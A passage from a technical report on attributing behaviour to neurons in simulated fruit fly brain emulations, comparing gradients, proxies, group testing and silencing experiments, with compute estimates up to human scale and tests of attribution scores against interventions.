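cosine ≈ |g| / √( |g|² + |g|² N/P ) = √( P / (P + N) )
```

| Random directions, P | 377 active neurons | 139,248 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

Without noise, this is a poor method. Changing each neuron slightly on its own would give the exact gradient after N pairs of runs, while the estimate from N random directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true gradient.

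With noise, random directions can be better than changing neurons separately, because every run provides information about every neuron. For the 377 active neurons, with a variance of 20, independent runs and σ = 0.1, random firing adds a standard error of about one spike to each neuron's score after 1,000 directions. Separate 10% changes would need 1,000 pairs of runs for each neuron to match this. The advantage depends on the network tolerating 10% changes to all its neurons at once, and shrinks or disappears if the changes must be smaller because they add up.

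### The slope of a smoothed readout

Evolution strategies can find a slope where ordinary differentiation gives zero because they average F over many random changes to the weights. This smoothed readout has a gradient even if F jumps.

The 170-synapse neuron loses its spike when its weights fall by 4.9%. If one multiplier scales all the weights, the slope of the smoothed spike count with respect to that multiplier is practically zero at σ = 0.01, 4.9 at σ = 0.05 and 1.9 at σ = 0.2. Silencing the volley removes one spike regardless of σ. The choice of σ therefore affects the score much as the slope of a surrogate does.

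Unlike a surrogate gradient, this is a true gradient even in a deep network, so integrated gradients would be complete for the smoothed readout, apart from sampling error.

Large random changes can also reveal that synapse groups matter when each is a backup for the other. With two groups of 170 synapses, σ = 0.1 gives both groups a slope of nearly zero, because changes that size almost never weaken both enough to prevent the spike. At σ = 0.5, each has a slope of 0.19. However, the slopes don't show that the groups are backups for each other, and at σ = 0.5 the analyst is describing an emulation with heavily scrambled weights.

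Patankar and Gowda used evolution strategies to train a small network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with roughly 149,000 weights, to recognise handwritten digits. That is slightly more weights than the fly brain has neurons. Their best version reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for surrogate gradients. They blame the gap partly on stopping after 100 rounds of training. Their variant uses simpler random changes that take less memory, but it still needs many runs. As with surrogate gradients, success in training doesn't show that the scores are accurate enough for attribution.

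### Group testing

Group testing asks which neurons the analyst can remove together without losing the behaviour:

1. Choose neurons that must stay, such as the stimulated neurons and the readout neurons, and silence all the others.
2. If the behaviour stops, split the silenced neurons into groups and test each group separately.
3. Permanently remove any group that the behaviour survives without.
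4. Split the remaining groups and repeat, down to single neurons.

If k of n neurons are necessary, finding them this way takes on the order of k log n tests. For three neurons among 4,459, that is about 36 tests (using base-2 logarithms), compared with 4,459 if each neuron is tested individually.

This estimate assumes that a group that fails the test contains a necessary neuron, and that removing more neurons never helps. Backups violate the first assumption, and the Space Invaders network violates the second. It can also be possible to remove either of two groups without losing the behaviour, but not both.

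Mahdavi and colleagues therefore retest successful removals together. If the combined removal fails, they apply the removals one at a time. In small artificial systems, combined removals failed in 73% of tests when two components backed each other up and never failed when the components' effects simply added, so frequent failures are a sign of redundancy.

Noisy readouts can also make the search fail, because one wrong result can remove a necessary neuron for the rest of the search. If each of 80 tests has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is below 2%. Suppose the analyst needs to distinguish an MN9 count of 20 from one of 12. With a cutoff of 16 and a variance of 20, averaging about 12 runs per test would give about a 90% chance of an error-free search.

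### The search for a walking circuit

Pugliese and colleagues found their three-neuron circuit by pruning. They first removed all the inactive neurons. At each step after that, they silenced one more interneuron, choosing less active ones more often, and restored it if the rhythm score fell below 0.5. They stopped when they couldn't remove any more.

Pruning can find neurons that back each other up, because once one is removed, the other becomes necessary. Which one remains depends on the order of removal, so Pugliese and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,024 times, also varying the neurons' unmeasured properties. E1, E2 and I1 remained in 636 of the runs. In another 102, a different inhibitory neuron, I2, replaced I1. Removing inactive neurons first saves many tests, but it also discards any that would have started firing once another neuron was removed.

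In this circuit, DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2, which excites I1. I1 then inhibits both excitatory neurons until its own activity fades and the cycle restarts. Pugliese and colleagues also simulated this small circuit using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the Shiu model's parameters, and the circuit produced rhythmic spikes. They did not test the full network with spiking neurons.

The three-neuron circuit preserves only what the readout measured. Stronger stimulation of DNg100 sped up the rhythm in the full simulation and in headless flies, but not in the circuit.

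An independent study traced connections from descending neurons that control walking and found a five-neuron circuit. It shares only one neuron with the simulation's three-neuron circuit, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026). Each study may have missed part of the real circuit, because the simulation didn't coordinate the left and right legs and the tracing study considered only direct connections from the descending neurons.

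Mahdavi and colleagues then used group testing on the same rate-based simulation. They always kept DNg100 and the 144 motor neurons, so the published circuit has 148 neurons in total. The search could make up to 400 evaluations, each of which tests one set of neurons and can require several runs. They ran it with seven random seeds:

| Seed | Evaluations | Neurons kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
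| 0, 5 and 6 | 80, 97 and 80 | 148 | The published circuit |
| 1 and 4 | 74 and 66 | 148 | I2 instead of I1 |
| 2 | 152 | 319 | Stopped too early |
| 3 | 89 | 4,046 | Stopped much too early |

The preprint's abstract correctly reports that three seeds found the exact circuit and five found one of the right size. Two other passages conflict with the detailed results. A summary says that all five seeds recovered the published minimum, and another passage says that seed 3 ended with 149 neurons.

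Circuits of the right size weren't all equally good. On 32 new sets of neuron properties, the published circuit's rhythm score was on average 0.017 lower than the full network's, within the limit of 0.05. With I2 instead of I1, the score was on average 0.078 lower, which exceeds the limit. Pugliese and colleagues had accepted the I2 version because they required only a score of 0.5.

Recovering the published circuit shows that group testing can work when a few neurons are essential and thousands are not. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery is not independent evidence about real flies, because the original researchers found the circuit with the same simulation and rhythm score.

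### When searching is no better than chance

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested a search method that starts with large groups and keeps several promising sets at once. In a 2,488-neuron simulation of the nerve cord, it did no better than random removal. Removing 276 neurons chosen by the search lowered the match with the intact motor response by 0.490, compared with 0.502 for 276 neurons chosen at random. Smaller removals gave similar results. This model also used firing rates, and all its neurons were excitatory because the data lacked transmitter labels.

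After the researchers added inhibition, the search could remove all 2,416 removable neurons with a loss of only 0.051. The stimulated and motor neurons, which the search always kept, could produce nearly the whole response on their own, so there was no hidden circuit to find.

In the male fly's brain and nerve cord, by contrast, the same search removed 62,844 neurons with a loss of 0.007, compared with 0.727 for random removal. It later reduced the network to the sensory and motor neurons plus 93 others, but by then the loss was 0.462. Group testing did worse than the search on this network, although it had only 250 evaluations instead of 1,200.

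Before starting a search, an analyst should therefore test whether the neurons that must stay in the circuit are enough on their own. For the fly's sugar response, these would be the sugar-sensing neurons and MN9. If MN9 stops firing without the others, the analyst could run group testing from 20 random seeds and compare the resulting circuits. Neurons that appear in every circuit are probably necessary, while those that replace each other are probably backups. Ten possible backups form 45 pairs, few enough to measure each interaction directly in the full emulation.

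## Compute and memory from fly to human scale

The search methods above save runs, and gradients save even more, but gradients need extra memory and a rewritten simulator. To compare the costs, suppose an analyst wants to know which neurons drive MN9 during sugar stimulation, under these assumptions:

- The fly emulation has 139,248 neurons and runs in real time. Its steps last 0.1 ms, so a one-second run has 10,000 of them.
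- Each condition needs 30 one-second runs with different random input, and 377 neurons are active.
- The proxy uses 10 ms time bins. Its training data cover the silencing of each active neuron and of 3,000 pairs.
- Shapley sampling uses 1,000 random orders with one run per condition. Group testing uses 80 tests of 12 runs each, repeated from 20 random seeds.

| Method | Runs | Time | Saved activity per run | Code changes | Reused for the next question |
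|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradients | 30 forward, 30 backward | 30 s plus backward passes | 11 GB | Simulator that supports backpropagation | Forward runs, if the stimulus is the same |
| Exact event-based gradients | 30 forward, 30 backward | 30 s plus backward passes | 2 MB | Simulator that solves for spike times, with its own backward pass | Forward runs, if the stimulus is the same |
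| Proxy model | 101,310 | 28 hours plus fitting | 56 MB during fitting | A switch to silence neurons, and a separate model | The proxy, within the range of its training data |
| Silencing every neuron | 4.2 million | 48 days | None needed | A switch to silence neurons | Results for every readout saved |
| Silencing active neurons only | 11,340 | 3.2 hours | None needed | Same switch | Results for every readout saved |
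| Shapley sampling | 377,000 | 4.4 days | None needed | Same switch | Results for every readout saved |
| Group testing | 19,200 | 5.3 hours | None needed | Same switch | Little, because the readout decides which groups to test |

The 11 GB holds two 4-byte numbers, the voltage and the input drive, for each neuron at each step. Automatic differentiation software often saves more than that. The wiring takes only about 0.12 GB, at 8 bytes for each of the roughly 15 million connected pairs of neurons.

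The exact method stores only spikes. At a mean rate of 1 Hz, recording which neuron fired and when takes 1.1 MB per simulated second, or 1.7 MB if the neuron's drive is also recorded. A sugar run has about a tenth as many spikes.

Silencing one neuron shows its effect on every readout, so an analyst who saves all the spikes from the 11,340 silencing runs (about 13 GB at 1 Hz) can later study a different motor neuron without running anything again. Doing the same with gradients takes 30 new backward passes, because each backward pass scores every neuron for only one readout.

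### Storing less for the backward pass

Checkpointing saves memory by repeating some of the simulation:

1. Run the emulation forward, saving its complete state every 100 steps and nothing in between.
2. Return to the last saved state and rerun those 100 steps, this time saving every step.
3. Do the backward pass through them, discard them, and move to the previous saved state.

The computer holds at most 100 saved states and 100 detailed steps at a time, a total of 200 instead of 10,000. This cuts memory use from 11 GB to about 0.22 GB but requires one extra forward run.

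The rerun has to reproduce the original spikes. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (Li, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can fail to do this. A delayed spike can still be in transit when one segment ends, so the saved state must include it. Adding synaptic inputs in a different order changes the rounding, which could add or remove a spike in a neuron near its threshold. Saving the original spikes takes only about 1 MB and lets the analyst check that the rerun matches.

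Backpropagation through a network the size of the fly connectome is already practical on one consumer graphics card. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* used a single RTX 3090 for each training process. However, its memory estimate omits the values saved for the backward pass, which take up more memory as the run gets longer.

Online gradient rules avoid the backward pass by updating derivatives as the simulation runs. The exact version stores the derivative of every voltage and drive with respect to every weight. For the fly, that is 278,496 values times 15 million weights, or about 17 TB. Keeping derivatives for only the 377 active neurons takes 0.42 GB, but updating them takes at least as much computation as 377 extra runs. With that much computation, the analyst could instead silence each of those neurons once and measure the actual effect.

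Approximate rules need much less memory. According to the BrainTrace documentation, its rule needs memory proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs, however long the run is. For the fly, that would be about 1.1 MB. *Traces Propagation* (2025) describes another forward-only rule, intended for training on small devices.

Rules that need this little compute and memory usually ignore how a change in one neuron affects other neurons later. Training can still work without these indirect effects, but they are most of what an analyst wants to learn from attribution. For example, if the readout is MN9's spike count, a rule that ignored all indirect effects would give nonzero scores only to the synapses onto MN9.

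### Cutting the number of runs

Skipping silent neurons saves the most time of any method in the table, reducing 48 days to about three hours. This loses nothing in the Shiu model, but it doesn't help with stimulation experiments and would help much less in a brain where most neurons are always somewhat active.

Silencing whole cell types also reduces the number of runs. With 8,000 types, 30 runs each would take 2.8 days, including the silent types.

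Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Forty-eight real-time machines could silence each fly neuron in turn in about a day. Copies of the fly can also share a graphics card, because they can all use one copy of the wiring and each needs only a few megabytes for its own state. Asis adapted the fly model to run simulations in batches this way.

Extra hardware can be more useful for running separate copies of a simulation than for speeding up one run. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard model of 1 mm² of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. On four Graphcore IPUs, processors with fast memory next to each core, it ran 22.7 times faster than real time. On eight, it ran only 15.6 times faster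 than real time, because the cores had to communicate more. Two copies on four processors each would therefore simulate almost three times as much per hour as one copy on eight.

Schöfmann and colleagues took about 134 seconds to set up the network and 0.044 seconds to simulate one second of its activity. If an analyst rebuilt the network for each silenced neuron, each setup would take about 3,000 times as long as the one-second run that followed. The code should therefore give each neuron a switch that the analyst can change without rebuilding the network.

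### Measured speeds for the fly

Wang, Theilman and colleagues ran the Shiu model on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips, which are designed for spiking networks (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, 2025). They used the sugar experiment to compare the chips with two ordinary simulators, Brian 2 and STACS.

In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran a larger network on one field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The network had 166,700 neurons from a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and its input was pictures of handwritten digits.

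The last column applies each speed to the 4.2 million simulated seconds needed to silence every neuron in the fly brain.

| System | Time per simulated second | Silencing every neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Brian 2 | 4.42 s | 214 days |
| STACS, 8 processes | 2.66 s | 128 days |
| One FPGA | 0.87 s | 42 days |
| Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | 0.054 s | 2.6 days |
| Loihi 2, 1 ms steps | 0.012 s | 14 hours |

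Li's simulator, which accepts models written for Brian 2, ran a full connectome on ordinary processors 5.43 times faster than the best Brian 2 configuration on the same computer.

The cortex benchmark gives a rough guide to how fast the fly model would run on a graphics card. In Schöfmann and colleagues' comparison, an RTX 4090 took 0.27 seconds to simulate one second of the cortex network. That network delivers about a billion spikes to synapses per simulated second, a figure that *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) also gives for a patch of cortex this size. The fly model has almost twice as many neurons, but at 1 Hz it would deliver only about 15 million. It should therefore run faster than real time on such a card, unless its uneven wiring slows it unexpectedly.

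Loihi 2's speed advantage over Brian 2 shrinks as the network becomes more active. It was 82 times faster in the sugar experiment, but only 2.4 times faster when every neuron fired at 40 Hz. Experiments that stimulate neurons or remove inhibition will tend to take longer than the table suggests. The FPGA also fell slightly behind real time on some demanding inputs, such as a continuous all-white picture.

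Wang and colleagues measured these speeds without recording spikes, because Loihi 2's spike counters slow the chip considerably. Counting only MN9's spikes would need a single counter, which might slow the chip much less, but an analyst should time this before planning thousands of runs.

The fast versions also differ slightly from the original model. Loihi 2 could not represent the largest weights, so Wang and colleagues capped 1,091 of them, and some neurons' firing rates changed. They also had to round the 1.8 ms synaptic delay to 2 ms because the simulation ran in 1 ms steps. Ye compressed the neuron states to fit the FPGA's memory. Average firing rates stayed within about 0.23 Hz of those in the uncompressed version, but only about 42% of individual spikes matched. An analyst can still compare intact and silenced runs on the same hardware, but should repeat the most important results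 on the original model.

### Why fast spiking hardware may not run backwards

These systems are fast largely because few neurons fire at any moment. A sugar run has about 12,000 spikes, each delivered to an average of 108 neurons, or about 1.3 million deliveries per simulated second. The backward pass of a surrogate gradient with a fast sigmoid sends a value through all 15 million connections at each of 10,000 steps, or 150 billion times. A graphics card that reads 1 TB of memory per second could read the connections that many times in a little over a second, but a chip built to send occasional spikes has no comparable way to do this.

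The hardware also has little room to store past activity. The 1,440 Loihi 2 cores that hold the fly emulation have less than 200 MB of synaptic memory in total. Ye's chip could not hold even the neurons' current states without compression. Saving those compressed states at every step would produce 5 GB per simulated second, about twice what the chip's external memory can accept in real time.

Wang and colleagues saved memory by letting many upstream neurons share one stored connection if they had the same weight onto a target. The target's core then receives the right input but no record of which neuron sent it. This works for forward runs with fixed weights, but a backward pass must send a separate result back to each upstream neuron.

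Silencing a neuron only requires another forward run with that neuron's output switched off. Spiking hardware is therefore better suited to perturbation methods, although other systems support both perturbation and gradients. Li's simulator, for example, includes a limited backward pass with surrogate gradients. Exact event-based gradients would suit spiking hardware better than surrogates do, because their backward pass sends signals between neurons only at the times of stored spikes, but the chip would still need to store those spikes and trace each connection in reverse.

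### Mouse and human scale

The same assumptions give these figures for larger brains. The mouse column uses the 70 million neurons that Eon plans to emulate.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,248 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| All voltages and drives, per simulated second | 11 GB | 5.6 TB | 6.9 PB |
| The same with checkpointing | 0.22 GB | 112 GB | 138 TB |
| Spikes only, at 1 Hz | 1.1 MB | 560 MB | 690 GB |
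| Silencing every neuron, at real-time speed | 48 days | 67 years | 82,000 years |

The last row is optimistic because large simulations rarely run in real time. According to Bossard and colleagues, simulating ten seconds of activity in a model of one human hemisphere with millions of neurons takes about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine, which is about 94 times slower than real time. A detailed model of part of the rat's cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, which is 864 times slower than real time.

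Storing the connections is difficult too. A 2021 simulation of macaque cortex fit 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses on one graphics card by regenerating connections from random numbers as needed. NVIDIA reports that each simulated second took about eight minutes. Li ran a network of about the same size for 100.5 simulated seconds on four computers. Li also ran a synthetic network of 860 million neurons for 0.1 simulated seconds on 30 computers.

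The largest mouse simulation cited in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers the cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, and used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Feng and colleagues themselves simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The computation took about 48 minutes, but they don't say how much time they simulated, so its speed relative to real time is unknown.

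Feng and colleagues estimated the connections between small blocks of tissue from brain scans but chose individual synapses at random, so the result was not an emulation of anyone's brain. In a smaller test, regenerating these synapses on demand and compressing their index cut memory use to 21.8% of the usual amount. An emulation can't regenerate its synapses this way because each one comes from a measurement. Storing 100 trillion synapses at 8 bytes each would take 0.8 PB.

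Running copies of the whole-brain model in parallel helps little at this scale, because each copy needs at least 4,608 nodes and LineShine's 22,680 nodes could hold only four. Silencing neurons in groups helps much more. If the human brain had 10,000 cell types, silencing each type in 30 runs would take 3.5 days at real-time speed. But an average type would contain 8.6 million neurons, so the result might show that a type matters without showing where in the brain.

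Group testing also scales well if very few neurons are necessary. Finding three among the human brain's 86 billion would take about 110 tests. If a million were necessary, the search would take tens of millions of tests. The redundancy that disrupts these searches in the fly would probably also be worse in the human brain.

Gradients have the biggest advantage over silencing in large brains. Scoring all 86 billion neurons would take sixty passes with gradients, compared with 2.6 trillion silencing runs. With checkpointing, the 138 TB of saved activity would take up only 7.5 GB of the 576 GB on each of the 18,432 nodes.

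Communication would be harder. Feng and colleagues' messages average 357 bytes because most neurons are silent at any given step. If each process had to send one 4-byte number per neuron in a backward pass, its messages would be about 3,000 times larger. But the main obstacle to using surrogate gradients on a human emulation would be their inaccuracy, which more computing power doesn't fix.

### When a proxy pays for itself

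A proxy costs a lot before it answers anything. An analyst can estimate how many questions would repay that cost:

```
questions needed = (training runs + fitting time) / (direct cost − cost of checking the proxy's answer)
```

All times here are machine time, and "direct time" is the time needed to answer one question by perturbing the emulation. In the fly example, the training runs take 28 hours, and we assume fitting takes another 24.

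For questions about single neurons, the proxy never pays for itself, because its training runs already contain the answers.

If the question covers all 70,876 pairs of active neurons, direct silencing takes 25 days. A proxy that predicts pairs well would save time even if it were used only for this question. It would take about 2.3 days in total, including 15,000 runs to check its 500 most interesting predictions.

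The proxy takes longer to save time overall when the questions are smaller. Suppose each question covers about 100 new combinations of silenced neurons, and the analyst checks ten of the proxy's predictions in the emulation. Each question then saves 2,700 runs, or 45 minutes, so it takes about 70 questions to recover the time spent building the proxy.

Fast hardware makes proxies less worthwhile. At Loihi 2's speed with 0.1 ms steps, silencing every pair directly would take about 1.3 days. The proxy would still take about 1.1 days, almost all of it spent on fitting, and its unchecked predictions could be wrong.

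The proxy is not necessarily simpler to run, either. With 10 ms bins, it performs about 1.5 billion multiplications per simulated second, one for each connection in each bin, while the emulation updates its neurons about 1.4 billion times. Bossard and colleagues note that small spiking networks can require about as much computation as elaborate population-average models. The proxy's advantages are that one run replaces 30, because it predicts the average response directly, and that it has only 100 sequential steps per simulated second.

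These estimates count only questions that the training data cover. A proxy trained on sugar runs would need new training runs before the analyst could use it to study grooming, and the analyst should add the compute for such runs to the estimate for each new behaviour.

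## Testing attribution scores against interventions

A surrogate gradient or a fitted proxy can score every neuron in an emulation with little compute, but the scores may be wrong. To check them, the analyst has to perturb some of the neurons and compare the measured effects with the scores. In the most thorough test on a fly model, gradients predicted the effects of single changes well, as long as the calculation matched the kind of change. That model doesn't spike, though, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on a spiking model.

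### The checking procedure

The readout, unit, replacement value and time window should be fixed before the analyst sees any scores. For the fly's sugar response, with its 377 active neurons, the check could go like this:

1. Score all 377 neurons with the cheap method.
2. Silence the 40 neurons with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.
3. Silence a random 100 of the other 337.
4. Compare the scores with the measured effects, both by rank and by size.
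5. Silence the neurons that seem to matter again, with new stimulus spikes. If none of the 140 had any effect, a 5% significance test would still pick out about seven.
6. Recompute the scores with new random seeds and, depending on the method, other surrogate slopes or refitted proxies. Silence any neuron that newly enters the top 40.

The random sample can catch important neurons that the attribution method scored too low. Silencing only the high-scoring neurons can show that some of them don't matter, but it can't reveal an important neuron with a score near zero, such as an inhibitory neuron that keeps another cell silent.

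If none of the 100 sampled neurons matters, then probably no more than eight of the 337 do, because a sample of this size would miss all of nine or more at most 4% of the time. The sample is less useful for finding one particular neuron, since a single neuron that matters has only a 30% chance of being in it.

The random sample also gives a fairer estimate of the method's typical error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tried to improve attribution patching in language models by measuring a few components exactly and shifting all the other scores by the median error of those measured. When they measured the highest-scoring components, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings. When they measured a small sample spread evenly across high and low scores, the error on Gemma-2-9B was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the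 same computing time checking more of the top scorers. Samples of 32 or 64 components gave most of the gain.

An analyst can skip the sampling for single neurons in the fly, because silencing all 377 one at a time takes only about three hours. Sampling is necessary for synapses, pairs of neurons and larger brains.

### Measuring agreement

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen important component scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. This requires a definition of "important", such as having one of the 20 largest measured effects. Perfect scores give an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

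**Rank correlation** compares the order of all the components by score with their order by measured effect. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is:

```
rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Here n is the number of components, and d is the difference between a component's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When most effects are zero, their order is mostly noise, so the analyst should also calculate the correlation for only the components with clear effects.

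**Precision at 20** is the share of the 20 highest-scoring components that are also among the 20 with the largest measured effects.

Attribution scores can have a high AUROC and still misrank many components. If 20 of 604 components are important and the AUROC is 0.97, an important component ranks below 3% of the other 584 on average, or about 18 of them. That is enough to push several important components out of the top 20.

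Multiplying every score by ten changes none of these measures. *SPADE* (2023) therefore uses AUROC to compare methods whose scores have different scales. But an analyst who wants to read a score as "spikes lost" also needs to compare the sizes of the scores and effects, for example by averaging the difference between them.

If the analyst has silenced only a sample, each of the 100 random neurons should count 3.37 times in these calculations, because it represents 3.37 of the 337.

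Noise in the measured effects also limits the agreement. Suppose the true effects vary between neurons with a standard deviation of one spike, and each measurement has a standard error of one spike. Even perfect scores would then correlate with the measurements at only about 0.7. Comparing results from two halves of the runs shows how much agreement to expect.

### FlyHack's test of every connection class

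Dhawan's FlyHack, an October 2026 preprint, tests attribution in flyvis, the model of fly motion vision described earlier. Flyvis has about 1.5 million connections, but all connections from one cell type to another share a single adjustable strength. There are 604 of these connection classes, few enough to perturb each one.

Dhawan did this in ten trained versions of the model, using two readouts. One was the motion that the model reported for a moving striped pattern. The other was the backward motion it reported when the dark and light stripes swapped at each step. The effect of a connection class was the fraction of the readout lost when Dhawan replaced its current with one of the following:

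- **Zero.**
- **Held-out mean:** its average current during films of patterns moving in other directions.
- **Counterfactual:** its current at each moment of the other readout's film.

A gradient-based score also depends on the value assumed to replace a connection's current. If the current is 10 and its average is 9.5, attribution patching multiplies the gradient by 10 when the replacement is zero, but by only 0.5 when the replacement is the average. The two scores can therefore be very different for a connection with a large, steady current.

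The table gives averages over the ten models and two readouts.

| Method | Replacement assumed by the score | Replacement in the test | Rank correlation | AUROC | True top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.93 | 10.0 |
| Attribution patching | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.13 | 0.93 | 9.7 |
| Attribution patching | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.87 | 0.97 | 13.1 |
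| Attribution patching | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.79 | 0.96 | 11.4 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.70 | 0.94 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.06 | 0.92 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.48 | 0.95 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.38 | 0.95 | 9.8 |

With the held-out mean, matching the score to the test raised attribution patching's rank correlation from 0.126 to 0.872 but its AUROC only from 0.933 to 0.970, so the mismatch would have been hard to notice from AUROC alone.

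Even the matched scores identified only about 13 of the true top 20 connections. Across the ten models and two readouts, 72 of the 400 places in the true top 20s belonged to connections outside attribution patching's top 40, and 127 belonged to connections outside integrated gradients' top 40. Perturbing only each method's 40 highest-scoring connections would have missed these.

Integrated gradients may have done worse because it scales all 604 strengths together, while the test changed one class at a time. The gradient at the model's actual strengths is closer to that test.

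The true importance ranking also depends on which replacement the intervention uses. On average, only about six connections were in the top 20 for all three replacements, so an analyst who reports "the 20 most important connections" should say how they measured importance.

Before running the test, Dhawan predicted an AUROC of at most 0.75 on the second readout in most models, but the average was about 0.94. In six models, however, the second readout was at most about 2% of the first, and dividing effects by such a small number makes some of them unreliable.

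The results show that ordinary derivatives can predict the effect of replacing one connection class in a recurrent fly model. The main limitation for an emulation is that flyvis neurons don't spike, so the results don't measure the accuracy of surrogate gradients.

### From a ranking to a working circuit

Dhawan next tested whether the highest-ranked connections were sufficient on their own, by setting all the others to zero and checking whether the model's output still gave the right motion in at least six of eight films. Meeting that threshold took a median of 320 of the 604 classes when connections were ranked by integrated gradients, and all 604 when they were ranked by attribution patching.

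Better scores would not have solved this. Ranking the connections by their measured effects also took a median of 320, because each effect was measured with every other connection working.

When Dhawan replaced the removed connections with their average currents from the same film, a search found much smaller circuits in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of these circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The motion could be read from the others only because the replacement currents contained information about the film. An analyst who finds a small circuit in an emulation should therefore check that it connects the stimulus to the readout.

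A success criterion with only a lower limit can also be misleading, so a criterion for MN9's spike count needs an upper limit too. Some sets of two to eight connections passed a test that required the readout to stay above 80% of normal, but similar sets pushed the readout to over 1,000 times normal.

The 50 published flyvis models also differed in which cells mattered. T4 and T5 are the fly's main motion-detecting cell types. With both silenced, 40 models got at most two of the eight films right, but two models still got six right. Silencing them also removed eight of the 34 cell types that feed the model's output stage, so some of the damage may have occurred there. Dhawan separately searched for small sets of cell types that kept T4 and T5 tuned to roughly their usual directions, and found them in 25 of the 50 models.

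An analyst who uses a fitted proxy has the same problem. For an emulation built from synapse counts, the equivalent check is to vary unmeasured properties, such as the weight per synapse, and repeat the most important interventions.

### Flagging unreliable scores

A method that predicts with little compute which scores are wrong would make many interventions unnecessary. Zhang and Wang (2026) developed one for language models in *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

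Most of the error in attribution patching came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, rather than from the curvature of the patched component's own response. The curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Corrections that use only the component's own curvature therefore don't work, and one produced errors of over 750%.

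Their correction adds a second-order term:

```
estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ
```

Here δ is the change in the component's activity, and H contains the second derivatives of the readout, which describe how the gradient changes. The software can calculate the extra term without storing H, and the full calculation takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into smaller steps and correct each one.

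The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, who receives the object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, who receives the object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
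| Pythia-410M, who receives the object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

A single correction more than doubled the error in the last row, because δ was too large for a second-order estimate.

Zhang and Wang flag suspect components by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. About a third of the flagged estimates were off by that much. In GPT-2, one component had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, well above the cutoff, and the correction moved it to 12th.

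### Why the correction fails at a spike threshold

Zhang and Wang's error bounds rely on the second derivatives changing gradually between the component's old and new activity, but a spiking neuron's output jumps. For the 170-synapse neuron, the first and second derivatives of the spike count are both zero, so the correction adds nothing and the warning ratio is undefined (zero divided by zero).

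The analyst could apply the method to a surrogate's smooth function instead. Take the upstream neuron that supplies 20 of the 170 synapses, and treat the voltage peak as a single decision to fire or not. With a sigmoid, the method gives:

| Steepness, per mV | First-order estimate of spikes lost | With the correction | Warning ratio | True loss on the smooth curve | True loss of spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
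| 1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.34 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.12 | 4.1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 1 |

The first row shows the most dangerous case. The estimate is only about a fifth of the true effect, yet the warning ratio is far below 0.3, which makes the estimate seem reliable. The ratio tests the estimate against the smooth curve, where the estimate is accurate, and does not measure how the curve differs from the spiking neuron.

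The correction is close to the true value at a steepness of 10 but far too small at 20. The analyst has to silence the upstream neuron to know which row to trust.

### The nearest tests on spiking networks

No published study seems to have compared surrogate-gradient scores for a spiking network's neurons or synapses with the effect of perturbing each one. Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026) ran the closest test in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*, but they scored parts of the input rather than neurons or synapses. Their small spiking network classified photographs with 64% accuracy. They divided each photograph into 64 patches and removed the highest-scoring patches first. They then averaged the network's confidence in its original answer over the removals, with a lower average indicating better scores.

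| Source of the scores | Patches turned black | Patches blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Surrogate integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.41 |
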